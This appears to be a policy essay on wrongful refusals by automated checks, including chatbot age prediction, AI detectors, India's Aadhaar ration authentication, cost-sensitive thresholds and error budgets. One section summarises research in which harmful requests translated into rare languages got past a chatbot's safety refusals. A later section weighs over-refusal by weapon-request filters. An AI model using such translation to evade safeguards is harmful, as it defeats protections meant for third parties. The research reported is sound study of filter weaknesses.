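The study was small, and the two groups of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. Later studies found more accurate detectors. In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues at the testing company ETS built detectors using essays from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. They achieved nearly perfect accuracy and found no bias against non-native speakers. But they trained and tested the detectors on essays from one exam, which is much easier than judging any text a user might submit. In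 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best commercial detector wrongly flagged almost no medium or long human-written passages, while an open-source one made far more errors.

The 61% figure therefore shouldn't be quoted as the error rate of today's detectors, but it does show what can happen when an institution adopts a detector without testing it on its own writers. The error rate at an institution depends as much on which product it uses as on how good the best detectors are. A college using a free tool from 2023 may still be wrongly flagging its foreign students, as the detectors in Liang's study did.

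In 2025, Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues tested open-source deepfake detectors on fake and genuine media that had circulated online in 2024. Compared with earlier benchmarks, a standard measure of how well the detectors told the two apart fell by about half for video and almost as much for audio and images. The measure combines missed fakes and false alarms, so it doesn't show how many genuine recordings the detectors called fake. In 2021, Loc Trinh and Yan Liu found that the error rates of three detectors differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between groups defined by race and sex. A platform that removed whatever such a detector flagged would remove some groups' genuine videos more often than others'.

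### Safety filters in languages with little data

Chatbot companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, or screen requests with a separate filter. These models and filters learn mostly from English examples, so they can miss harmful requests in other languages. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English. An attacker who tried each request in several of the rarer languages succeeded 79% of the time. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times.

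When a safety filter misses harmful requests in a language it handles badly, a company that tries to fix this leakage may create exclusion errors. The easiest fix is to refuse anything doubtful in that language, but then a Zulu speaker with an innocent medical question gets no answer.

Social media has had a similar problem. At Meta's request, the consultancy BSR reviewed how Meta handled posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. It reported in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed Arabic posts at a higher rate than Hebrew ones. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR thought the classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, because the dialect was less common in the training data and because that data repeated the mistakes of human reviewers. Speakers of a less common language can therefore be harmed by a poor filter or by the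 lack of one, and a regulator can't tell which from the amount of training data alone. Regulators would need companies to publish how often they refuse harmless requests in each language, which companies seldom do.

### How far the comparison with rations holds

The ration evidence applies most directly to checks whose last step requires a document. A household in Jharkhand could lose its grain because an official had not linked its Aadhaar number, and an adult with no valid photo ID can similarly get stuck in ChatGPT's teen version.

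Fingerprint checks and facial age checks also wrongly flag the same people repeatedly. A labourer with worn fingerprints fails the check every month, and an adult whose face looks too young will be flagged again the next time.

ChatGPT's age prediction resembles ration authentication less when it comes to repeated checks. Ration customers scan a finger at every purchase. ChatGPT's prediction can change at any time, but it stops once a user has verified her age, so OpenAI could remove much of the harm by making verification available to every account.

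Jharkhand's estimates of hardship don't apply to a chatbot's teen mode, because the consequences of refusal are very different. Text detectors can do more serious damage than teen mode, since a wrongly accused student may fail a course. She also can't switch to another detector, because the university chose it.

People refused by a chatbot such as ChatGPT can usually switch to a rival product or run an open model on a computer, while a Jharkhand family depended on its ration shop. Shared infrastructure such as California's age signal would remove part of that advantage, because the rival product would receive the same wrong age.

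The people each check is meant to stop also behave differently. Few ration cards in Jharkhand were fake, so officials could have let customers with failed scans collect their grain on a signature without admitting many impostors. Australian children, however, are trying to get past the age check. In eSafety's survey, 69% of parents whose child had an Instagram account before the ban said the child still had one afterwards. An easy override would let many children through, and they would tell their friends how it works. eSafety instead requires a second, stronger check, such as a bank or ID check, when there is reason to doubt the first result. That stops more children, but the 17-year-old with no passport is again asked for a document she doesn't have.

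## Counting the wrongly refused and weighing them against the abuse prevented

An age check that wrongly flags 2% of adults may or may not be worth using, depending on how many adults that is, how many of them can clear themselves, and how many children the check keeps out. We can work through the numbers using the invented chatbot with 100 million accounts.

### Who the check flags

Suppose that 10 million of the accounts belong to minors. The check catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 2% of the adults.

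| | Accounts | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 10 million | 9 million | 1 million |
| Adults | 90 million | 1.8 million | 88.2 million |
| Total | 100 million | 10.8 million | 89.2 million |

One in six flagged accounts belongs to an adult, so if the company announced that it had moved 10.8 million children to a safer version, it would overstate the number by a fifth.

The proportion of flagged accounts that are mistakes depends heavily on how many minors use the service. If only 1 million accounts belonged to minors, the same software would flag 900,000 minors and 1.98 million adults, so more than two thirds of the flags would be wrong. The vendor's error rates alone are therefore not enough for a regulator to work out how many flags are wrong.

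The errors also fall unevenly. Suppose the software flags 8% of people in one tenth of the adult population, perhaps because they look young, and 1.33% of the rest. The average is still 2%. Suppose also that people in that tenth are less likely to have a usable identity document, so 30% of those flagged can't clear themselves, compared with 5% of those flagged among the rest.

| | The worse-served tenth | Other adults | All adults |
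|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9 million | 81 million | 90 million |
| Wrongly flagged | 720,000 (8%) | 1.08 million (1.33%) | 1.8 million (2%) |
| Flagged and unable to clear themselves | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Adults who stay restricted | 216,000 | 54,000 | 270,000 |

The worse-served tenth of people receive 40% of the wrongful flags but 80% of the lasting restrictions. They are six times as likely as everyone else to be wrongly flagged and, once flagged, six times as likely to remain restricted, so overall they are 36 times as likely to face a lasting restriction.

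In this example, the company would reduce the 270,000 further by making the second check easier for the worse-served tenth than by removing the software's bias. If it made the software equally accurate for everyone, still wrongly flagging 2% of adults, 135,000 would stay restricted. If it left the software alone but gave the worse-served tenth a second check they could complete as easily as everyone else, only 90,000 would.

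### Attempts, people and months

Public debate about Aadhaar often confuses failed attempts with people refused. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* reports that about 20.3 million of 312 million monthly biometric authentications fail, and concludes that they affect more than 20 million Indians each month. But many of those failures are repeat attempts by the same people. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) cites a survey in Rajasthan where fewer than a quarter of beneficiaries passed on the first attempt, but about 96% passed within four.

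For a chatbot, as for a ration shop, a monthly error rate isn't enough to work out how many people are wrongly refused over a year. Suppose the company rechecks every account each month and wrongly restricts 2% of adults, or 1.8 million, for that month. If the errors are independent from month to month, an adult has a 78.5% chance (0.98¹²) of keeping access all year, and the other 21.5%, about 19.4 million adults, lose it at least once. If the errors are persistent, the same 1.8 million adults lose access every month. Both cases produce 21.6 million wrongful restrictions a year, so a designer has to follow the same people from one month to the next to tell which is happening.

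In *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh*, Singh and Chhatre (2019) counted authentication failures among ration cards. In the first half of December 2017, 94,030 of about 3.77 million cards, or 2.5%, failed authentication. Of these, 5,264 had also failed in November. If failures were independent and November's rate was similar, only about 2,350 cards would have failed in both months.

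So some of the errors were persistent, though far from all. If each card either always fails or fails purely by chance, about 3,000 cards that always fail would be enough to explain the overlap, with the other 91,000 failing by chance. At that rate, roughly a quarter of the state's cards would fail at least once in a year.

The real number of persistent failures was probably higher, because a household that gave up after November made no attempt in December and so wasn't counted. The logs also don't separate persistent failures from temporary ones. Singh and Chhatre found that 92% of the failures were recorded as biometric mismatches, a category that covers both dirty scanners, which someone can wipe, and poor fingerprints, which customers will still have next month. In People's Archive of Rural India's *When the man knows you, the machine doesn't*, a ration shop attendant in Bengaluru says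 that people whose prints fail must re-enrol, even if she has known them for a long time. The reporter notes that nobody knows what to do if the new prints fail too.

### One identifier, many services

A labourer whose fingerprints are too worn to scan can have the same trouble at the bank and the phone shop. Muralidharan and colleagues counted 183 central government schemes that used Aadhaar and 301 further uses by states. According to a 2019 survey they cite, 609 million people had linked their Aadhaar number to a bank account and 345 million had used it to get a SIM card. When all these services check the same record, an error in it leads several of them to refuse the same person at once, and the error is still there at next month's check.

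Suppose five rival chatbots have the same 90 million adults and 10 million minors as potential users. Each wrongly refuses 2% of adults and wrongly admits 10% of minors. They could run five separate checks whose errors are independent, or all rely on one shared age credential.

| | Five independent checks | One shared credential |
|---|---|---|
| Adults whom at least one service refuses | 8.6 million | 1.8 million |
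| Adults whom all five refuse | Practically none | 1.8 million |
| Minors who get into at least one service | 4.1 million | 1 million |

Real services would fall somewhere between the columns, since different companies' software probably misjudges many of the same young-looking faces. Fewer adults are ever wrongly refused under a shared credential, but those who are cannot turn to a competitor, as they could if each company ran its own check.

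*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) uses the term "systemic failure" for cases where every system fails the same person, and measures it by dividing the observed rate of such cases by the rate expected from chance. If two services each refuse 2% of people independently, both will refuse the same person 0.04% of the time. If a shared credential causes the refusals, both services refuse the same 2%, which is 50 times as many people.

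Some philosophers and computer scientists think the danger of shared algorithms is exaggerated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider employers who all rank job applicants with the same algorithm. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm. They accept that varied algorithms would improve people's chances of finding a job if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, but reply that this implicitly assumes more jobs are available.

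Their reply doesn't apply to an age check. A chatbot has no fixed number of places, so refusing one adult doesn't make room for another, and the total number shut out does rise when services share a check. Their point that discrimination is easier to find and remove when all outcomes come from one algorithm still applies. The bottom row of the table also supports sharing, because with five separate checks a determined 15-year-old can keep trying until one lets him in.

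### How much abuse the check can stop

The number of refusals is a poor measure of the abuse prevented. Banerjee reports that the economist Reetika Khera traced one widely cited figure for Aadhaar's savings to its source and found that it was the total money paid through the system, mistaken for the fraud eliminated.

Even an accurate check stops only the kind of abuse it tests for, which for an identity check means impostors and claimants who don't exist. Before the fingerprint check, about 20% of the grain in Jharkhand's trial areas went missing, and at most 3% of ration cards were fake. If fake cards drew average rations, a perfect test for them would have recovered about three of those 20 percentage points. Stricter matching would have excluded more families without recovering the other 17.

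Aadhaar checks were better suited to cooking gas, where much of the theft went through fake accounts. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a study by the economist Prabhat Barnwal of an earlier reform that paid gas subsidies through Aadhaar-linked accounts. Household purchases fell by 11 to 14% where the government introduced the reform, and recovered when the reform was withdrawn. Barnwal had no matching household records, so some of the fall may have come from genuine customers who were shut out. But most of it was among the largest buyers, which suggests fraud.

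False sales records, which dealers in Jharkhand also produced, can defeat a check even in the channel it covers. The Wire reports the testimony of Mohini Devi, a 77-year-old in Delhi. Records showed that she authenticated and collected five kilograms in January 2018, but her fingerprints had failed that month and she received nothing.

In the chatbot example, the check tests whether the account holder seems to be a minor, so it can't stop a minor from using a parent's account. If 3 million of the 9 million flagged minors did that, the check would protect 6 million children and still wrongly flag 1.8 million adults. That is one adult for every 3.3 children protected, up from one for every five. Tightening the threshold would catch more minors on their own accounts, but not those using a parent's.

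### A rule for choosing the threshold

Age-prediction software usually produces a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to decide which scores lead to a restriction. The standard answer in machine learning is to choose, for each case, the decision with the lowest expected cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the rule. For an age check it needs three quantities:

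- *p* is the probability that the account belongs to a minor, given everything the software has observed.
- *E* is the cost of an exclusion error, here restricting one adult by mistake.
- *L* is the cost of leakage, here letting one minor through.

Restricting the account is a mistake only if the holder is an adult, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *E*. Leaving the account alone is a mistake only if the holder is a minor, so its expected cost is *p* × *L*. The company should therefore restrict the account when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *E*, which is the same as

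*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

The right threshold for restricting an account depends only on how bad it is to let a minor through compared with wrongly restricting an adult. If the two errors are equally bad, the company should restrict an account when it is more likely than not to be a minor's. If letting a minor through is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%, and the company will restrict some accounts that have nearly an 80% chance of belonging to an adult.

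The rule works only if the probability is accurate. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical example in which missing a disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. Patients with a true risk of 40% should be flagged, but an overconfident model puts their risk at 23% and misses them, which removes the entire benefit of choosing the right threshold. The same distortion would turn a true 60% into 77%, so a chatbot company with a 70% threshold would restrict accounts that it should leave alone under the rule.

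The harm of an exclusion error also varies by person. An adult who clears herself with a selfie loses a minute, while one without documents may lose full access for years. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that the rule can account for this by giving each case its own threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being stuck in the restricted version counts as a harm of 1, clearing oneself as 0, and letting a minor through as 0.3. For most adults, who have a 5% chance of getting stuck, *E* is 0.05 and the threshold is 14%. For the tenth of adults the system serves worst, who have a 30% chance, the threshold is 50%.

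A company may not know who belongs to that tenth, and minors would have a reason to claim that they do. Separate thresholds might also be illegal discrimination, depending on what defines the group. A second check that everyone can complete would lower *E* without these problems.

A designer can compare two settings of the whole system by adding up the harm from errors across all accounts. *THORS* (2018), a paper on cost-sensitive classifiers, weights each error rate by how common that type of case is and how much harm the error does. In the running example, the total is 1.8 million × *E* plus 1 million × *L*.

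Suppose a stricter setting would catch 95% of minors but wrongly flag 4% of adults. Compared with the original setting, it would stop another 500,000 minors and wrongly flag another 1.8 million adults. The change is worth making only if letting one minor through is more than 3.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging one adult. For the original setting to be better than no check, letting a minor through had to be only more than 0.2 times as bad. A company that defended the stricter setting with its overall totals, 9.5 million minors caught and 3.6 million adults flagged, would hide how many more adults the change flags for each additional minor it catches.

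What belongs in *L* depends on what is being protected. Muralidharan and colleagues distinguish benefits that leave less for others when one person uses them, such as grain, from benefits that don't, such as a place at a farmers' advice session. Stopping the wrong person from taking grain leaves more for others. A child who uses a chatbot takes nothing from adult users, so the case for keeping her out has to rest on harm to her or to other people.

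### What Jharkhand's reform cost per rupee

The same method applies to reconciliation, the Jharkhand policy that cut grain deliveries to shops whose records showed unsold stock. In the late areas, beneficiaries bore 22% of the first month's cut and the other 78% came from reduced leakage, so each rupee of leakage stopped cost beneficiaries 0.28 rupees. In the early areas, the split was 34% to 66%, and beneficiaries lost 0.52 rupees per rupee of leakage stopped.

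Let *w* be the weight on a rupee that beneficiaries lose, relative to a rupee of leakage stopped. The reform breaks even when *w* times the beneficiaries' loss equals the leakage stopped. If *w* is higher, the reform does more harm than good.

| | Share of the cut that beneficiaries bore | Beneficiaries' loss per rupee of leakage stopped | Break-even weight | Break-even weight if the government's whole saving counts |
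|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late areas, first month | 22% | 0.28 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Early areas, first month | 34% | 0.52 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Early areas, all four months | 49% | 0.96 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The last two columns differ because the government also saved the grain that families lost. A finance ministry might count that saving as a gain, since it could spend the money on something else. Someone who thinks the state owed those families the grain would leave it out.

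Economists often assume that a rupee is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. If we set *w* this way, the first month in the early areas was a net loss if ration households had less than about half the income of whoever benefited from the savings. That is plausible if the money went to the general population, but not if it went to other programmes for equally poor people, because *w* would then be about 1.

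There are reasons to weigh the harm to families more heavily. The averages count a small loss for many households the same as a total loss for a few, but in the first month about 13% of beneficiaries in the early areas received nothing as a result of the policy. A family that loses a whole month's grain suffers more than ten families together that each lose a tenth. The table also omits the extra trips to the shop. The four-month figures leave so little margin that any extra weight on hungry families makes the reform a net loss, at least if the government's saving from their missing grain isn't counted as a benefit.

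On its own, the fingerprint check did not reduce leakage on average, and it imposed costs on beneficiaries. It was therefore a net loss if those costs count at all, unless one credits it with making reconciliation possible.

At the other extreme, Andhra Pradesh's biometric smartcards, which the same researchers had evaluated earlier, raised workers' reported weekly earnings from the rural employment scheme by 24%, with no change in government spending. The time beneficiaries saved was alone worth 260 million rupees, more than the system's cost of 240 million. Because beneficiaries gained on average, giving their interests more weight strengthens the case for the system. Officials never made the smartcards compulsory and were generous with overrides. A government should ask whether another design would avoid the loss before it debates whether *w* is 2 or 3.

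### When the harm from misuse is severe

Weighing errors by how much harm they do can justify very strict checks. Suppose an AI model's filter is meant to stop requests for help with building a weapon, and that answering one such request would be 9,999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The filter should then refuse any request with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, even though the request is almost certainly innocent. The case for accepting this is that victims of an attack didn't agree to the risk and can't be compensated if they die, whereas a chemistry student whose question is refused can look in a textbook.

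However, dangerous requests may be very rare. If one request in a million is dangerous, and the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest, it will refuse about 22,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops. That would not be justified even if stopping one dangerous request were worth 9,999 wrongful refusals. If half of the attackers it stops get the same help elsewhere, stopping one request would have to be worth about 44,000. A better filter that wrongly refused only 0.1% would refuse about 1,100 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Severe harm is therefore a strong reason to pay for a more accurate filter, but a weaker reason to make an inaccurate one stricter.

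Large estimates of harm are also easy to abuse. Nobody can measure the harm from an attack that hasn't happened, so an official who wants a strict check can always choose a higher figure. The people who choose it seldom suffer from the wrongful refusals. This is a reason to make them publish and defend their figure, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

When the benefit is food, refusing it can itself be a severe harm. An opinion in the 2018 Aadhaar judgment of India's Supreme Court, quoted by the advocacy group Centre for Financial Accountability, holds that basic entitlements such as food grains "can brook no error". This makes better sense as a demand that families get their grain even when a fingerprint scan fails than as a demand for a system without errors. No system, including the old paper one, could be free of errors. In the 2019 survey that Muralidharan and colleagues cite,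 1.5% of people lost rations because of Aadhaar problems and 3.2% because of other problems.

Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that a 2% exclusion rate would affect over 20 million people in India, and say that society should consider this unacceptably high. They also argue that cost-effectiveness is as much a moral imperative as reducing exclusion, because India collects little tax and money lost to corruption can't pay for anything else. They regard a focus on savings as a legitimate political choice.

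Surveys give that choice some support. In one, 87% of respondents approved of the government making Aadhaar mandatory, and in another, 67% of the people whom Aadhaar had shut out of a service were still satisfied with it. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that people are used to struggling to get what the government owes them, so satisfaction may partly reflect low expectations. Opinion also depends on how well the system works. In the Jharkhand villages with online fingerprint checks, 64% of households that had used the machines wanted them removed. Majority approval also doesn't settle what the state owes the minority who go hungry.

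The philosopher Kathleen Creel offers a different test, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss. She argues that people whom a system shuts out everywhere can reasonably reject it if a feasible, low-cost alternative would reduce that exclusion. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that the argument works for hiring, but it fits the 216,000 adults in the worse-served tenth quite well. If the company could let most of them through with a second check that doesn't need a passport, their complaint is justified, however many children the first check protects. If no such alternative existed and the harm to children were grave, their complaint would be much weaker.

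## Setting an error budget and measuring against it

A check can be worth having even if it wrongly refuses some people. Somebody has to decide how many wrongful refusals are too many, notice when the number exceeds that limit, and act. Software engineers handle a similar problem with an error budget, a maximum amount of failure that they set in advance along with a consequence for exceeding it.

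### Where error budgets come from

The error budget comes from site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping its online services running. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, it addresses a tension between product developers, who want to release new code quickly, and reliability engineers, who want to slow them down because changes break things. Without an agreed budget, the outcome could depend on who negotiated better.

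So the two sides agree on a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and the error budget is one minus the target. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service with that target that receives a million requests in four weeks has a budget of 1,000 failed requests. Releases go ahead as usual while budget remains. If the service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts every change except urgent fixes and security patches until the service meets its target again. The team must also investigate the cause of any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget.

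Most of the benefit of an error budget comes from halting launches when it is used up, because developers who know this will happen to their own launches start asking for more testing themselves. Google's *Implementing SLOs* warns that unless an organisation commits to acting on the budget, the target (the service level objective, or SLO) becomes one more figure to report.

Some of Google's assumptions don't suit a check that refuses people. Google sets the target where almost all users should be happy, and tries not to beat it by much, because extra reliability costs money and slows new features. But a chatbot with 90 million adult users could keep 99.9% of them happy while locking out the same 90,000 for good. A budget for wrongful refusals is only a maximum, and somebody still has to correct every wrongful refusal within it.

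Google also uses revenue to decide how much reliability to buy. In its example, a service that earns $1 million should spend no more than $900 to move from 99.9% to 99.99% availability. A chatbot company that reasoned this way might spend almost nothing on adults who are stuck in the restricted version, especially if they keep using it. A regulator or legislature should therefore set the limit, and the company shouldn't be able to loosen it when it becomes inconvenient, as Google's teams are allowed to.

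### What to count

Google usually counts failed requests against an error budget, which suits a service where a failure delays the user by a second and the next request probably works. At an identity check, 1,000 failures could be 1,000 people who each got through on the second try, or ten people who each failed 100 times. A budget for wrongful refusals should count people. Its error rate should be a share of everyone who is entitled, whether or not they tried, because otherwise the rate improves whenever a refused family gives up.

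The length of the refusal matters too. In the running example of an invented age check on 100 million chatbot accounts, suppose the regulator allows no more than 0.1% of adults to remain restricted seven days after the software flags them. An adult who clears herself with a selfie in a minute doesn't count towards the limit. If everyone still restricted after a week stays restricted, the 270,000 lasting restrictions worked out earlier are the ones that count.

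| | Adults | Most the limit allows | Still restricted after seven days | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worse-served tenth | 9 million | 9,000 | 216,000 | 2.4% |
| Other adults | 81 million | 81,000 | 54,000 | 0.07% |
| All adults | 90 million | 90,000 | 270,000 | 0.3% |

The overall rate is three times the limit. The rate for the worse-served tenth is 24 times the limit, and the rate for everyone else is within it. A limit on the overall rate alone would be too weak. If the company gave the worse-served tenth a second check that they could complete as easily as other adults, the total would fall to 90,000, exactly what the limit allows, but 36,000 of those adults would belong to the tenth, whose rate would be 0.4%. To bring that group's rate down to 0.1% without changing the software, the company would have to enable 79 of every 80 wrongly flagged members to clear themselves.

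The regulator has to name the groups before the check starts, or the company can choose groupings that hide the problem. Age, disability, type of work, region and possession of an identity document are obvious choices, based on whom fingerprint and face checks have failed so far.

Seven days is also too long a limit for some services. A family that depends on subsidised grain can't wait a week, so a ration check needs a limit on households that go home without grain. Even for a chatbot, a single cut-off counts an eight-day restriction the same as an eight-month one, so the company should also publish how many adults are still restricted after a month and after a year.

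Choosing one limit is harder when services share infrastructure. Google's storage systems, for example, serve some products that need instant answers and others that can wait. Making everything extremely reliable would usually cost too much, so Google offers separate levels of service. A government could likewise set a much tighter limit for food than for SIM cards, even though both rely on Aadhaar. But a bad Aadhaar record would cause failures for both, so the ration shop could meet its limit only if it had another way to serve the customer.

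Operators will argue about whose fault a refusal was. Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has exceeded its error budget may carry on with other work if a company-wide network failure caused the outage, or if another team's service caused it and that team has already frozen its own releases. At a ration shop, that exception could excuse everyone, because the dealer can blame the connection, the phone company can blame the machine and the state can blame UIDAI. *Embracing Risk* counts a network outage against the budget and treats everyone as sharing the responsibility. That rule is better for refusals, because the customer gets no grain whoever is at fault.

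Errors recorded in the wrong category can also hide a missed target, and Thurgood requires a team to work on reliability when this happens. India's cooking gas scheme could be recording some errors as customers' unwillingness to authenticate, so an auditor should check a sample of those cases.

### What happens when the limit is passed

Google's remedy for exceeding an error budget, a freeze on changes, would leave the faulty check running and refusing the same people, so the remedy here has to affect the check itself.

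The mildest step is to stop extending the check to more places or services, which limits the damage but doesn't help anyone already shut out. Going back to the old method does help them. Ration shops in Jharkhand could have gone back to paper cards without letting in many impostors.

A chatbot company that went back to asking users their age could put as many as 9 million minors back into the adult version for the sake of 270,000 adults. An automatic rule with that effect would probably be abandoned after its first use. Google mentions gentler responses, such as slowing releases as the budget runs low. The equivalent here would be to raise the threshold, so that the software restricts only the accounts it rates most likely to belong to minors until the company has fixed the second check. A regulator should write down the exact step beforehand, because the company will have reasons to prefer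 a smaller one once it has exceeded the budget.

Compensation gives an operator a reason to care about people it could otherwise refuse at no loss. If the company owed each adult a dollar for every day stuck after the seventh (an invented rate), 270,000 stuck adults would cost it $270,000 a day. But an adult would have to prove her age to claim the money, and she is stuck because she can't. The company would pay people who proved their age late and nothing to those who never did. A regulator could avoid this by using a survey to estimate the number of stuck adults, charging the company for that number, and spending the money on helping them pass the age check.

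Any penalty for wrongful refusals also tempts the company to weaken the check, so the regulator needs to set a limit on leakage as well.

### Starting with a check that refuses nobody

A check can run silently before it refuses anyone, with the software recording its decision on each account but not acting on it. In the running example, if the company recruited adults whose ages it knew from other evidence, it would find that the software flags 8% of the worse-served tenth and 1.33% of other adults.

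A silent trial would not show how many flagged adults can clear themselves, because nobody has a reason to take the second check. The company would have to ask a sample of them to try it. The trial also would not show how people behave once a refusal affects them. For example, children have no reason to borrow a parent's account until the check blocks them.

A silent trial is still a good way to find bad records. If Jharkhand's machines had logged which cards had no Aadhaar number while dealers went on accepting paper, the state would have had a list of the families about to lose their grain, and time to visit them. In California, chatbot companies could run such a trial during the six months before they have to act on the state's age signal. They could contact some of the users it marks as under 18 and find out how many are adults.

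The next stage is to enforce the check for a small share of users, a practice Google calls canarying. If the chatbot enforced its check on a random 1% of accounts, about 2,700 adults would get stuck instead of 270,000, and 2,160 of them would be in the worse-served tenth, which is plenty to show a breach of the error budget. A ration scheme would start with a few districts, chosen at random so that officials can compare them with the rest, as in the Jharkhand trial. Officials usually prefer to start where the network is good and the staff are keen, but then they learn little about the villages where the check will fail.

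Before moving on from each stage, the operator should have to show that every group is within the limit. This puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to expand and gives it a good reason to fix problems early, because unresolved problems delay the expansion.

### Measuring refusals

The company's logs show who was flagged and who hasn't cleared, but not which of those people are adults. If no minors have cleared themselves after seven days, 9.27 million accounts are still restricted, and only 2.9% of them belong to adults. Someone has to survey the account holders to estimate that share. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 29 adults, which would put the number of restricted adults between roughly 170,000 and 370,000. Even the low end is well above the 90,000 that the limit allows.

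An interviewer who determines each person's age by asking for a passport will repeat the mistake the survey is meant to find. School records, a work history or a short conversation would be better evidence, because they don't depend on the document the person lacks.

The survey also has to reach people who have stopped trying. An adult who gave up and closed her account no longer appears among the restricted accounts, so interviewers should start from the list of everyone the software ever flagged. For welfare, they should start from the list of beneficiaries from before the check began, because later lists leave out the families officials removed. Even the earlier list misses people who were put off applying. Only a survey of ordinary households will find them, and it has to be done in person because a telephone survey misses people who have no phone of their own.

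Showing that a system is within its limit takes a larger sample than showing that it is far over it. Suppose a tester recruits *n* adults from one group at random and follows each through the whole process for seven days. If a proportion *p* of the group ends up wrongly restricted, the chance that none of the *n* does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 3,000, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So if none of the 3,000 is wrongly restricted, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the group's rate is below 0.1%. A much smaller sample couldn't show this, even with no errors.

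By contrast, the 2.4% rate in the worse-served tenth would show up quickly. A sample of 125 people from that group would have a 95% chance of including at least one who was stuck.

A sample of 3,000 is a bare minimum, and good systems will often fail a test that small. If a group's true rate were 0.05%, half the limit, the sample would still probably include one or two wrongly restricted people, and the system would fail. Larger samples are fairer because a system can pass with a few wrongful restrictions.

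| Adults tested in the group | Most wrongful restrictions that still show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 22% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 39% |
| 30,000 | 20 | 92% |

Among 3,000 people, seven or more wrongful restrictions would show that the rate is above the limit. One to six would be inconclusive, so the rules have to specify how to treat that result. Before an expansion, it should count against the operator. After launch, a regulator might reasonably want firm evidence of a breach before it switches off a check that protects children.

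People who drop out and can't be reached can hide an error rate above the limit. Suppose 2,400 of the 3,000 complete the test without trouble and the other 600 drop out. If just 1% of those 600 are stuck, that is six people, and the true rate is 0.2%, twice the limit. People who find the process hard are the most likely to drop out, so the tester should spend money on finding the dropouts before recruiting more people.

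Testing many groups also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If 20 groups were all exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one passing would be about 64%. Repeating the test each year reduces this risk. Some groups, such as people who have lost their fingers to leprosy, are too small or scattered for a sample of 3,000, so officials should seek out their members and try to get every one through.

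### Why the operator should not be the only judge

Google calls its monitoring system a "neutral third party", although Google owns it. This arrangement works well enough inside a company, where both teams can see the data. India's experience with Aadhaar shows what can go wrong when the public can't see the data.

In an audit that reached Parliament in 2022, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India examined the process meant to stop anyone from getting two Aadhaar numbers. UIDAI told the auditors that the process was 99.9% accurate. By November 2019 it had cancelled about 475,000 duplicate numbers, roughly 0.04% of all those issued. The two figures are compatible, but the 475,000 includes only the duplicates that UIDAI found. Residents had reported 5,388 cases to its Bengaluru office alone over five years. The auditors couldn't see the equivalent records at other regional offices, and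 headquarters said it had no breakdown by office.

The auditors complained that they had no way to check the 99.9% figure. They didn't show it was wrong, and they conceded that the reported duplicates were few compared with the total. Banerjee adds that UIDAI has given no outside body access to the live database to test its accuracy. The figure also concerns duplicates, so even if it is right, it doesn't measure how many genuine holders the system turns away at the counter.

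UIDAI had something like an error budget. Its contract with the company that ran its technology set targets for wrong matches and wrong rejections, and provided for damages when the company missed them. The auditors found that the company regularly missed both targets. UIDAI's technical centre recommended damages of 132.9 million rupees for the period up to January 2019, but UIDAI imposed none. UIDAI argued that payments for biometric services were not part of the sum used to calculate damages, and that damages had reached the 20% cap every quarter anyway. In November 2016, with UIDAI's consent, the company had also agreed to waive its claims against the biometric suppliers whenever UIDAI waived the corresponding claims against the company.

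Although there were targets, measurements and a penalty, no supplier paid for a wrongly rejected fingerprint. UIDAI had an interest in protecting Aadhaar's reputation and its relations with suppliers, and nobody outside could force it to act. It later signed contracts directly with three new biometric suppliers that included damages for missed targets.

Justice D. Y. Chandrachud had objected to this arrangement in 2018, in his dissent from the Supreme Court's decision to uphold Aadhaar. According to The Wire's *Why Justice Chandrachud Believes Aadhaar is Unconstitutional*, he pointed out that UIDAI administers, monitors and investigates the project and also sets up the body that hears complaints about it.

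The operator has to collect the data, since no one else sees every transaction. But an independent body, such as a national auditor or statistics office, should draw the samples, have a legal right to the logs, and publish the results without the operator's approval. Its tests should cover the whole path to the service. NIST's independent tests of age-estimation software cover only the estimates made from photographs, so they don't measure who fails the document check afterwards.

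### Whether a state may budget for denying a right

The obvious objection to a 0.1% limit is that it gives official permission to deny a right to one person in a thousand. Justice Chandrachud made the strongest form of this objection in his dissent from the 2018 judgment, where he wrote that no failure rate in social welfare "can be regarded as acceptable". The Centre for Financial Accountability wrongly credits this passage to Justice A. K. Sikri. According to Scroll.in's *Majority vs Chandrachud*, Chandrachud also held that rights "cannot be made to depend on algorithms or probabilities", and that the government should not be able to make Aadhaar compulsory for benefits.

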